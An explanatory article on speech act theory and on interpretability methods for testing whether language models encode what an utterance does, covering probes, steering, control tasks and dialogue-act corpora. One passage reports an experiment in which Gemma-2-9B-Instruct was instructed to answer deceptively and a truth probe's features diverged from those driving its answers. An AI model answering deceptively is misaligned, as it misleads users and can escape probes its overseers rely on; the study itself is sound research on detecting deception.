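# Do language models represent what an utterance does as well as what it says?

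## What an utterance says and what it does

Speech act theory, a part of the philosophy of language, studies what people do in speaking, such as asking, promising, warning, apologising or resigning. It grew out of lectures that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) objected that philosophers had long treated every statement as an attempt to describe some fact. Often a speaker isn't describing anything, and one who is may also be warning or promising.

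Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text in which people perform all these acts. The models now answer requests and write what look like promises, and developers use them to screen people's messages for threats. Researchers can test whether the numbers inside such a model vary with the act, or only with the words and grammar that usually accompany it. Their experiments use distinctions from Austin and his successors and methods from interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

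### Three acts in one utterance

Austin began with sentences like "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". In the right circumstances, someone who says this is making a bet, not reporting one. Austin first separated these "performatives" from statements, but he gave up the division because making a statement is also an act. He replaced it with a way of analysing any utterance.

In one of Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!" The *locutionary act* is saying those words with their ordinary sense, with "her" referring to a particular woman. The *illocutionary act* is what the man does in saying them: he urges, advises or orders someone to shoot. The *perlocutionary act* is what he brings about by saying them: he persuades the other person, or gets them to fire. Philosophers call the kind of illocutionary act the *force* of the utterance. What the utterance brings about in the hearer,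 such as belief, fear or compliance, is its *perlocutionary effect*.

Someone who hears "It is going to charge" may understand every word, and know which animal the speaker means, without knowing whether this was a warning. A speaker may also have warned people who feel no alarm. Austin offered a rough test for telling an utterance's force, such as warning, from its effect, such as alarm: "I warn you that…" can itself be a warning, but nobody alarms anyone by saying "I alarm you that…".

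### Force applied to content

Most later work uses notation from the American philosopher John Searle. In *What is a Speech Act?*, Searle (1965) compared sentences such as "Will John leave the room?", "John will leave the room" and "John, leave the room!" A speaker would normally use the first to ask, the second to predict and the third to order, but in each case the speaker refers to John and attributes the act of leaving to him. Searle called this shared element the *propositional content*, and he later wrote the whole act as F(p), where F is the force and p is the content.

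The grammar of those sentences shows their force, but the grammar of "You'll have the report by Friday" doesn't. Let p be the state of affairs in which the person addressed has the report by Friday. If a receptionist who has seen the courier's schedule says the sentence to a waiting client, it is a prediction, and the receptionist was wrong if Friday passes with no report. If the analyst who is writing the report says it to the same client, it is a promise, which the analyst has broken if no report comes. If a director says it to an assistant whose job is to get the report from the auditors, it is an order. An assistant who fails has disobeyed, but the director hasn't been mistaken. The words, the grammatical mood and p are the same in all three cases, but F differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry makes the same point with "You'll be more punctual in the future",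 which might be a prediction, a command or a threat.

By Searle's rules, however, a promise must concern a future act of the speaker, and an order must concern a future act of the hearer. Strictly, then, the analyst promises to deliver and the assistant is ordered to obtain, and p is only the outcome both acts are meant to bring about. Force therefore limits content. For example, nobody can promise to have done something last week. In ordinary text, "I'll" tends to go with promises and "you" with orders. In an experiment, a classifier that detected only who is supposed to act would therefore tell many promises from orders without detecting force.

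Philosophers still disagree about whether F(p) divides utterances in the right place. Austin's locutionary acts were saying that something is so, asking whether it is, and telling someone to do something. Searle thought these acts already had force, so he replaced them with the neutral content p. *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (2024) defends Austin, arguing that Searle conflated two kinds of force. One is putting a content forward as true, and the other is the social significance of doing so, such as making a prediction or a promise. On this reading, the receptionist, the analyst and the director all *say that* the addressee will have the report, and they differ only in the social significance of saying it. If that is right, a model whose internal states separate statements from questions may have captured only Austin's linguistic level, which does not distinguish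 the receptionist from the analyst.

### Five classes of act

English has hundreds of verbs for illocutionary acts. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle sorted these acts into five classes, based mainly on the point of the act, the mental state it expresses, and its *direction of fit*. Direction of fit is whether the words have to match the world or the world has to be made to match the words. Searle explained it with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows, writing down whatever he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. But if both lists have bacon and the man has bought pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting the word on his list. The shopper can't, because his list was a guide to what he should buy.

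| Class | What the speaker does | Direction of fit | State expressed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives (now usually "assertives") | Commits to the truth of p | Words to match world | Belief | State, predict, conclude |
| Directives | Tries to get the hearer to do something | World to match words | Desire | Request, order, ask |
| Commissives | Commits to a future course of action | World to match words | Intention | Promise, vow |
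| Expressives | Expresses an attitude to something both sides take for granted | None | Regret, gratitude and others | Apologise, thank |
| Declarations | Makes p true by declaring it | Both at once | None | Resign, appoint, declare war |

Questions count as directives because the speaker is trying to get an answer. Searle also wanted to merge promises and requests, since they share a direction of fit, but reported that he couldn't because a promise binds the speaker, while a request need not bind the hearer.

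The classes are also coarser than force. A request and a command have the same point, and so do a suggestion and an insistence. "Clean up the room" is an order when a general says it to a private, but something much weaker when the private says it to the general, because of their ranks. The authority to give orders need not come from an institution. In Searle's example, an armed robber can order people to raise their hands because the robber has a gun, while an unarmed stranger could only ask. A transcript might contain no sign of the gun.

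### What a request, a promise and an assertion require

Searle went further and tried to list the conditions under which a speaker has performed a particular act. He worked them out in full for promising and sketched them for other acts in the same way. *Preparatory conditions* must hold beforehand for the act to make sense, the *sincerity condition* is the mental state the speaker expresses, and the *essential condition* is what the utterance counts as.

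| | Request | Promise | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A future act of the hearer | A future act of the speaker | Any proposition |
| Preparatory | The hearer is able to do it, and it isn't obvious that the hearer would do it anyway | The hearer would prefer it done and the speaker believes so; it isn't obvious that the speaker would do it anyway | The speaker has some basis for thinking it true |
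| Sincerity | The speaker wants it done | The speaker intends to do it | The speaker believes it |
| Essential | Counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it | Counts as taking on an obligation to do it | Counts as a commitment to its truth |

An order adds the preparatory condition that the speaker has authority over the hearer. Searle revised the essential condition for assertion more than any other. In 1965 he described it as an attempt to inform and convince the hearer, which brings a perlocutionary effect into the definition. His later taxonomy requires only that the speaker commit to the truth of what they say. This seems better, because a witness who expects the jury to disbelieve every word is still asserting.

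A speaker can sometimes perform an act even when one of its conditions fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Austin in separating misfires from abuses. A passer-by who announces a new name for the liner *QE2* misfires because they have no authority to name it, and the ship keeps its name. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming abuses the procedure but still makes a promise. Austin argued that if a promise needed an inner act of commitment as well as the words, every bigamist and welsher would have an excuse. *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), a chapter of Searle's book on the subject, generalises the point by arguing that a speaker can violate a condition that is part of the concept of an act and still perform the act. To allow for insincere promises, Searle revised the sincerity condition so that the speaker takes responsibility for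 having the intention, whether or not they have it. This is why it is absurd to say "I promise to do it but I do not intend to".

A lie therefore has the same force as an honest assertion. A perfect detector of assertions would treat them alike, so detecting a lie requires finding a mismatch between what the speaker expresses and what the speaker believes. Whether the words frighten or persuade anyone is a separate fact about the hearer.

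### Indirect speech acts

"Can you pass the salt?" is grammatically a question about ability, but at dinner it is a request. Searle explains this through the conditions for requesting, one of which is that the hearer is able to do what is asked. The speaker asks about that condition when the answer is obvious, so the hearer looks for a further purpose and recognizes the request. On this account, the speaker performs two acts at once, asking a question and, by asking it, making a request. Speakers can also make requests using the other conditions. "I'd like you to pass the salt" states that the speaker wants the act done, which is the sincerity condition, and "Will you pass the salt?" asks about the future act.

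The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rod Bertolet denies the speaker performs a second act. On his view, the speaker has asked a question and thereby revealed a wish, which a helpful hearer then acts on. Mary Kate McGowan and colleagues defend the standard account against him. "Can you pass the salt, please?" seems a poor case for Bertolet because it makes no sense as a mere inquiry. His view fits "Do you intend to quit smoking?" better, since the speaker may hope that the other person will quit without suggesting it. The encyclopedia's own criterion is that the speaker must intend the hearer to take the words as a request (or a suggestion) and must make that intention discernible. Human annotators labelling such sentences must also decide whether the speaker is making a request or suggestion or only revealing a wish, and they won't all decide the same way.

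### Convention or intention

Austin argued that an utterance gets its force from convention rather than from the meaning of its words. He called the illocutionary act "a conventional act", and this is hard to dispute for bets, verdicts and weddings. Certain words from a certain person on a certain occasion count as the act because a procedure makes them count. Grammar can play a similar part on a smaller scale. Sadock, in *Speech Acts*, notes how directly the imperative form is tied to requesting.

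Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, agreed that convention makes some utterances the acts they are, as in verdicts and weddings, but denied that these cases are typical. Someone who calls to a skater, "The ice over there is very thin," is giving a warning. Conventions of English fix what the words mean, but Strawson could find no further convention that makes saying them a warning. The utterance is a warning because of what the speaker is openly trying to do.

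To spell out "openly" he drew on Paul Grice's 1957 analysis of meaning. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends

1. to produce a response in the hearer (say, the belief that the ice is thin),
2. that the hearer recognise intention 1, and
3. that this recognition be part of the hearer's reason for the response.

A person who plants Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene has only the first intention. The planter wants the police to suspect Smith without noticing the planting, and so hasn't told them anything. Strawson found a case that meets all three conditions and still isn't communication. One person arranges false evidence, knowing that another is secretly watching, and counts on the watcher to infer a well-meant wish to convince them of something. Strawson therefore added a fourth intention, that the hearer recognise the second, and admitted that someone might devise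 a case that requires a fifth.

On Strawson's account, the intentions that make up an utterance's force are ones the speaker could admit without spoiling the act. This condition is a by-product, but it has proved more important than the regress. Showing off doesn't meet it. Neither does insinuating, because the speaker wants the hearer only to suspect the intention. If Strawson is right, much manipulation has no force of its own, and it would be a mistake to look for it as another kind of force alongside requesting and promising.

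Intention alone isn't enough either. Searle imagined an American soldier, captured by Italians, who recites the only line of German he knows, hoping they will take him for a German officer. The line, from a poem by Goethe, asks about a land where lemon trees bloom. The soldier has all of Grice's intentions, but he plainly doesn't mean "I am a German officer" by it. Searle concluded that a speaker using words literally must intend the hearer to recognise the intention through what the words conventionally mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case from Mitchell Green, in which a suitor fumbles for an engagement ring. Sidney can see that a proposal is coming, but the suitor hasn't proposed until he says it. Strawson himself ended with a scale that has warning someone about ice at one end and redoubling at bridge at the other. A bridge player who lets the word slip may have redoubled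 without meaning to.

### What a reader of text has to go on

The two accounts have different consequences for a reader who has only text. If force is largely conventional, much of it is visible in the text. Searle's list of devices that indicate force includes word order, punctuation, the mood of the verb and phrases like "I promise", all of which survive in writing. Stress and intonation don't, though Monash University's *Meaning and speech acts* treats punctuation and typography as their written counterparts. On this view, a model that responds to "I hereby promise" has picked up part of what makes a promise a promise, not just a trick of wording. But the devices can mislead. "No, I didn't, I promise you I didn't" contains "I promise" but is a denial. Conventions also often depend on who is speaking. In cricket, a call of "Out!" dismisses the batsman if it comes from the umpire, but not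 if it comes from a spectator.

If force depends on the speaker's intention, the sentence is only evidence of its force, and sometimes weak evidence even for a reader who knows the language well. The reader is then much like an overhearer, who may lack the context needed to interpret a remark and can get it badly wrong, as Monash University points out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* gives an example from reported speech, "She said that she would be more punctual in the future", from which nobody can tell whether she was predicting, promising or practising lines from a play. Earlier text may supply the missing context, for instance by mentioning that the speaker is the one writing the report. On this view, a fair test of a model has to include the context, and a model that tracks force should respond differently to the same sentence when the context changes.

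It is harder to say what a model's own text does. Searle held that to treat marks as a message, we must suppose that a being with certain intentions produced them; nobody would try to decipher Mayan hieroglyphs that they knew to be the work of water erosion. By that standard, it is unclear whether a chatbot's "I promise" is a promise. The convention view makes it easier to count as one, as the careless bridge player shows, although Austin also required an appropriate person in appropriate circumstances. Experimenters can leave this question open and ask what force a competent reader would give the text.

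### Looking inside a language model

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a list of numbers for each token, thousands of them in a large model, and then revises the list dozens of times. Each round of revision is a *layer*, and a token's list at a given layer is a *hidden state*. In each layer the model mixes in information from other tokens, so the hidden state at "Friday" can depend on a remark ten lines earlier. The model uses the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. In most current models, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the clue that "You'll have the report by Friday" is a promise comes in the next sentence, the hidden states for the promise itself can't reflect it.

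The commonest instrument for finding a property in hidden states is the *linear probe*. A researcher collects hidden states for, say, a thousand promises and a thousand predictions, and fits a weight for each position in the list, so that the weighted sum

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

comes out high for promises and low for predictions. Here the h's are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The researcher then tries the probe on fresh examples. Its simplicity is deliberate, since a more powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself from raw information about the words. Even so, a successful probe may have latched onto vocabulary. One of the controls against this is the *surface-matched pair*: two inputs that share the words under test and differ in the act, like the report sentence following two different openings.

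The weights of a probe also define a *direction* in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. A cruder way to get a direction is to subtract the average hidden state for predictions from the average for promises. Researchers can then try *steering*. While the model runs, they replace each hidden state h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and watch the output. If the model is asked what the speaker is now obliged to do, and it starts to describe an obligation where before it described a forecast, that is evidence that the direction affects what the model does. A probe alone can't provide this evidence. A large α can also ruin the output.

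Unlike a probe, which can find only what someone thought to label, a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list, often tens of thousands or more. Researchers then collect the texts on which a given direction is most active and name it after what they have in common. The name is a guess until someone tests it, because a direction that looks like "promise" may turn out to be active on any sentence with "I'll" in it.

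Papers commonly report how well a probe or other detector works as an *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. With 100 promises and 100 predictions there are 10,000 pairs, and if the promise scores higher in 8,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, but it can overstate how well they work in practice. Suppose 10 messages in 10,000 are coercive. A detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest could well have an AUROC above 0.9, but it would also raise 999 false alarms.

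Experimenters also have to choose which kind of model to examine. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Given "Can you pass the salt?", it may continue with the next line of a novel. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further to respond helpfully to users, and it treats most of what a user types as a request. Comparing the two shows whether a distinction came from predicting text, in which case the base model already has it, or from learning to respond, in which case only the tuned model does.

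## What would show that a model tracks force

Suppose a linear probe trained on a model's hidden states from requests and assertions sorts 95% of new examples correctly. "The model represents force" can mean at least five things, and this result alone supports only the weakest of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that machine learning researchers often use "representation" loosely for any pattern of numbers inside a model. In the stricter sense, the pattern has to carry information that the system can use.

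| Claim about force | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can recover force from hidden states | Accuracy above chance on fresh examples |
| Independent of wording | A probe can recover it when words and grammar give no help | The same, on data where neither vocabulary nor grammar predicts force |
| Prominent | Force is among the main ways hidden states vary | The share of variation that force explains beyond words, grammar and topic |
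| General | One code serves different contexts | A probe trained on one kind of text works on another, and orders the examples there much as a probe trained on them would |
| Used | The model's output depends on it | Changing the code changes what the model does, and equally large changes elsewhere don't |

The claims are partly independent. A model could use force in a form that no linear probe would find, and force could be prominent in its hidden states without affecting any of its replies.

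### Why decoding is a low bar

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they can't tell anyone more about force than the text does. If a transcript never mentions the robber's gun, no hidden state will reveal it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the general point with an inequality. Applied to force, it is

I(F; H) ≤ I(F; S)

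where F is the force, H the hidden states, S the text, and I the mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal if no two texts produce the same hidden states.

This condition almost always holds for the kind of network behind most current language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, except for a set of model weights that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of reaching. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts that gave the same hidden state, and they reconstructed exact prompts from the hidden states at a single layer.

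The hidden states of a network with random weights also contain exactly as much information about force as the text does, although nobody would say that such a network understands requests. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing for linguistic properties may not be well grounded unless researchers define how easy a property is to extract. Using linear probes is one rough way to do this. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which the model's later layers could easily compute too, so a property it finds is at least in a form those layers could use.

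### Grammar can do a probe's work

A probe that separates requests from assertions may be detecting grammar rather than force. Suppose a dataset contains 100 requests, 90 interrogative ("Can you send the file?") and 10 declarative ("I need the file by noon"). It also contains 100 assertions, 90 declarative ("The file is on the server") and 10 interrogative ("Did you know the office shuts at five?", said to pass on the news). A probe that detects only grammar will call every interrogative a request and every declarative an assertion, and so will classify 180 of the 200 utterances correctly.

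| | Interrogative | Declarative | Correct for a grammar-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided set: requests | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Lopsided set: assertions | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Crossed set: requests | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Crossed set: assertions | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On the lopsided set, this probe gets 180 of 200 right, or 90%, using only the information about force that grammar supplies. On the crossed set it gets 100 of 200 right, which is no better than guessing.

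Even the 95% from the opening example would be weak evidence if it came from the lopsided set. A probe could reach it by getting all 180 typical sentences right and guessing at chance on the 20 atypical ones, for another 10. Researchers who can't build a crossed set should at least report accuracy on the atypical sentences separately, because a probe that uses only grammar would get none of them right, while a perfect detector of force would get all 20 right.

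It also matters which set the probe was trained on. If a probe trained on the lopsided set falls to 50% on the crossed one, that shows only that this probe relied on grammar. The model may still represent force, since training does little to make a probe use it when grammar alone gives 90% accuracy. The fair test is to train and test a new probe on crossed data, where grammar doesn't predict force.

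Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a real case of this kind in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They probed the language model Qwen3-14B for whether it was handling a deductive, inductive or abductive problem (abduction is choosing the best explanation), taking each type from a different benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate, but so was a probe for which benchmark a problem came from. When the researchers subtracted whatever they could predict from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response, the first probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

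The conclusion that the separation was entirely due to format goes further than the data allow. One benchmark supplied all the deductive problems and no others, so removing differences due to source necessarily removed the differences between deductive problems and the rest, even if the model did encode deduction. The data therefore can't show whether the separation came only from format or partly from deduction itself. A study that took its requests from emails and its assertions from an encyclopedia would have the same problem, and no later statistical correction could fix it.

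### Controls for wording

Even when grammar and force are varied independently, a model could still identify requests by their vocabulary, because words like "please" and "appreciate" turn up in requests of every grammatical form. Surface-matched pairs control for this by using the same words in the part being tested. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) uses messages from people showing something they had made. Both messages in a pair end with the same words ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."), but one opening implies that the sender wants acknowledgement and the other implies that the sender wants criticism.

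Kwon writes that the sender's intent is unreadable at the shared ending, so a probe there would be at chance by construction. This is true only before the first layer. After that, a token's hidden state also draws on earlier tokens, and the result by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the state at the last token differs whenever anything earlier in the prompt differs. In Kwon's own check, when the openings contained telltale words and the probe had seen those wordings in training, the probe was already perfect at layer 6, the earliest layer tested. A probe can therefore detect that "blunt" occurred ten words earlier even when the final words are identical.

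A better safeguard in Kwon's study is *held-out phrasings*. Kwon wrote eight wordings of each intent, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so that remembering particular words would not help. To check that the wordings were different enough, Kwon ran a *bag-of-words baseline* on the same split, a classifier that uses the number of times each word appears in a message but ignores word order. It scored 0.48, roughly chance, so word counts would not explain any success by the probe.

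Word meaning is one such explanation. Hidden states for "blunt" and "frank" resemble each other, so a probe trained on one may respond to the other, whereas a bag-of-words classifier treats them as unrelated. A tougher baseline would average *static word embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that give similar words similar values whatever the context. Or the experimenter can make the bags of words identical, as in this pair:

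- Ana, not Ben, is writing the report. Ben tells the client, "You'll have the report by Friday."
- Ben, not Ana, is writing the report. Ben tells the client, "You'll have the report by Friday."

Ben is most naturally read as predicting in the first version and promising in the second. Both versions contain the same words the same number of times, so a baseline that ignores word order can't beat chance. A probe that succeeds on many pairs like this has found something about how the words relate. But it may have found only that the speaker is the person doing the work, which usually goes with promising but isn't the same thing. To separate the two, the experimenter would need cases such as one in which Ben is writing the report but has just told the client he is making no promises.

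### Controls for the probe

A hidden state often contains far more numbers than the experiment has examples, so a probe has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of its training data. On a small test set, it may also score well by luck. Researchers estimate this effect by shuffling the labels at random, training again and repeating. In Kwon's experiment, with 120 messages, the best of ten shuffles scored between 0.56 and 0.61 depending on the layer, so a score of 0.6 with the real labels could have been luck. Shuffling can't show whether a probe detects force or only grammar, because it breaks the labels' link to both, so a grammar-only probe would pass this test easily.

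Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a probe may memorise. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the *control task* they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45, so that a given word always had the same meaningless answer. Unlike shuffled labels, these answers carry over to the test set, but only for a probe that has memorised which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

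selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have memorised much more of what it got right. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first. One could build a similar control task for force by assigning "request" or "assertion" at random to each verb and checking whether the probe can learn the assignments.

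Pimentel and colleagues rejected the reasoning behind this. They argued that, in terms of information, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding the answer, so researchers should use the best probe they can find and compare it with what word identity alone provides. When they did so, BERT's hidden states gave higher estimates than the control for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the more practical objection that the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe read from a model with random weights. Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same hidden states, but it is less reliable for comparing models.

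### Prominent and general codes

None of these controls shows how strongly force shapes hidden states. In *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), probes on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores don't show that the speaker's identity shapes the hidden states more, because they come from different tasks and even a faint signal can be easy for a probe to read.

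Their alternative is to run the prediction backwards. A regression predicts the hidden states from a set of known features, and the researchers record the proportion of variation it fails to explain. They then drop one feature and fit the regression again. For force, the contribution would be

unexplained variation without force − unexplained variation with everything

where "everything" includes words, grammar and topic. If the difference is near zero, force adds little to what the other features already account for, however well a probe can decode it.

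Principal component analysis is simpler and needs no labels. It finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most, and researchers then look at which sentences lie at either end of each direction. In *The Emergence of the Pragmatic Dimension in Instructed-LMs*, Mazzaccara and Bernardi (2026) applied this method to 400 sentences crossing form with intent. The result depends heavily on the choice of sentences. If they differ in little besides form and force, one or the other is likely to account for the most variation, whereas in ordinary text the subject matter might account for much more than either.

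The obvious test for a general code is to train a probe on one kind of text, such as emails, and try it on another, such as film dialogue. Success isn't conclusive, because two probes can each do fairly well by relying on different cues. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, found that probes for rhetorical questions transferred between two datasets but often disagreed about which examples were the most rhetorical. Their measure of agreement is worth copying. It takes the examples each probe ranks highest and divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one. Noise can also make rankings differ, so researchers should compare this overlap with the overlap between two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset.

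### Whether the model uses it

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a language model represents something. One is that the system uses the information to perform its task. Another is that the system can misrepresent, so that the representation explains its failures as well as its successes. For instance, if a model's hidden states mark a prediction as a promise, the model should go on to treat the speaker as having given their word. The paper rejects this second requirement. The requirement is still an attractive source of experiments, because a model's mistakes are the cases where its code for force differs from the utterance's actual force.

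Testing for use means intervening. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes two ways besides steering. The first, *amnesic probing*, deletes what the probe reads. If w is the probe's list of weights, the researcher replaces each hidden state h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves nothing along the probe's direction, and then checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it doesn't, the model may still have been using the property, since a second copy could exist elsewhere. The other way, *activation patching*, runs the model on both members of a pair and copies the part of the hidden state that the probe reads from one run into the other. With Ana and Ben, the researcher would copy from the promise into the prediction and ask the model whether Ben has broken his word if Friday passes with no report. The answer should change. The answer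 to "What is the client waiting for?" should not, because the content is the same in both.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the features a probe reads can differ greatly from those a model uses to answer. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and took an existing probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features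 flipped 1%.

The highest figure is high partly because the researchers chose those features for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more informative because it shows that the features that looked most important in the probe's weights had only a small effect on what the model did, although a larger one than random features. Removing the influential features shortened the hidden state by less than 6% on average, so features can affect the answer considerably while making up a small part of the hidden state.

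Random controls matter just as much in steering, because a large enough push in any direction can change a model's output. The standard control is to steer with *matched random directions*, which have the same length as the learned one but point anywhere. If N random directions are tried and k do at least as well as the learned one, the estimated probability of doing so well by chance is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

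Sahoo and colleagues got p = 0.286 with 20 random directions, so 5 of the 20 matched or beat theirs. Kwon used 48, so the lowest possible p was 1/49, or about 0.02. None of the 48 beat the learned direction in the main test, though the best came close. On a different contrast, the random directions did better and Kwon reported a null result.

Comparing against random directions is a fairly weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, most random directions have little to do with anything the model computes. A harder test would be to steer at the same strength along a direction for some other real property, such as politeness or interrogative grammar. If pushing towards "polite" changes the model's answers about obligation as much as pushing towards "promise" does, the effect isn't specific to force.

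### Experiments on human readers

Psychologists have similarly tested whether people register the act a remark performs when they read it. In one set of four experiments, students read short scenes, such as one in which Jenny tells a forgetful roommate, "Don't forget to go to your dentist appointment today." The word "remind", which was not in the remark, then appeared on a screen, and the students had to decide quickly whether the remark had contained it. They took 1,037 milliseconds on average to reject words that named the remark's act, against 960 when the remark performed a different act ("I'll bet you forgot to go to your dentist appointment today"). They also wrongly accepted the words more often, in 6.4% of cases against 1.5%.

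The later experiments tested other explanations. The remarks that performed the act had taken longer to read, so the second experiment used longer control remarks, and the difference remained (1,099 milliseconds against 1,047). But students might have checked their memory for longer because "remind" seemed like a word they could have read. In the third experiment, they therefore only had to decide whether a string of letters was an English word. Having the act in mind should speed up this decision, and students were faster after the remarks that performed the act (1,002 milliseconds against 1,095). The fourth experiment used controls that differed from the original remarks only in tense or in the person they were about, and students were still faster after the remark that performed the act (887 milliseconds against 999).

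Like the best probing studies, these experiments compare closely matched inputs, with controls revised when a simpler explanation turns up. The last one uses something close to a surface-matched pair, although changing the tense or the person also changes the propositional content. The experiments differ from probing mainly in that they measure behaviour. A delay in a student's response is evidence that recognising the act affected what the student did next, whereas a probe may find information that the model never uses. But the delay reveals little about how the mind encodes the act. The students may have had the word "remind" in mind without any general code for reminders, and the experiments can't show how prominent such a code would be.

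Another experiment kept the sentence the same and changed the remark before it. "I have a credit card" can lead up to an offer if someone has just said they can't pay for a ticket, and do something else after a different remark. *Speech act recognition in conversation* reports that people identified the act in such cases with very high accuracy, and that they read the same sentence at different speeds depending on the act. The reading times began to differ at the first word, when readers had seen almost nothing of the sentence, so the difference must have come largely from the earlier remark. Readers may have been expecting a particular act, or the remark may have affected their reading in some other way. Keeping the sentence the same can't show which explanation is right, in people or in a model.

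## What dialogue-act corpora label and what models learn from them

To train a probe for force, researchers need hundreds or thousands of utterances that people have already sorted by force. The obvious sources are *dialogue-act* corpora, collections of conversations in which annotators have labelled each utterance's function from a fixed list. Two of the best known date from around 2000, when engineers hoped that knowing an utterance's function would help computers recognise speech and summarise meetings. The labels in these two corpora cover much that Searle's five classes leave out, such as showing that one is still listening, but they barely distinguish some acts that he analysed at length, such as promising.

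### How force becomes a label

Annotators split a transcript into stretches that each perform one function, then label each stretch after reading the surrounding text. Their guides differ on what the label describes. The DIT++ *Annotation guidelines*, written for a scheme that contributed to the international standard ISO 24617-2, tell annotators to indicate what the speaker was trying to achieve. This is close to Strawson's view of force. *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca, 1997), the manual for the Switchboard telephone corpus, treats plans and intentions as a deeper level of description and calls its own labels shallow.

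| | Material | Labels | "Could you send it?" | "I'll send it by Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Telephone calls between strangers | 42 | Action-directive | Offers, options and commits |
| ICSI meeting corpus | 75 real meetings, each about an hour long | About 50 | Command | Commitment |
| DailyDialog | Over 13,000 short dialogues from a website for learners of English | 4 | Directive | Commissive |
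| ISO 24617-2 | A standard, with no corpus of its own | Dozens | Request | Promise |

DailyDialog's other two labels are "inform" and "question", so its list is the closest to Searle's. The ISO standard is the most elaborate, because an utterance can have several labels at once, each in a different dimension. *Amulet* (2025), which uses dialogue acts to judge conversations with chatbots, lists some of these dimensions, including keeping or giving up the turn, stalling for time, correcting oneself, and social obligations such as thanking. As late as 2019, nobody had annotated a large corpus with the full standard, probably because it is so complex.

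### Promises are scarce and threats have no label

For Switchboard, a "robot operator" connected paid volunteers who had picked the same topic, such as recycling or sports. According to MATE, a European survey of annotation schemes, nine linguists labelled 1,155 of the calls. *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* (Shriberg, Bates and colleagues, 1998) gives the count for every label in 197,000 utterances. Plain statements of fact made up 37%, backchannels such as "uh-huh" 19% and opinions 13%. Only 719 utterances (0.4%) were action-directives, the class for requests and orders. Offers, options and commitments together numbered 109 (0.06%), about one for every ten calls.

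The speakers in Switchboard are strangers chatting about topics such as recycling, so they have little reason to make requests of each other and even less to make promises. A classifier could mislabel all 109 utterances in the category that includes promises and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so a high score on Switchboard is almost no evidence that a classifier can recognize promises.

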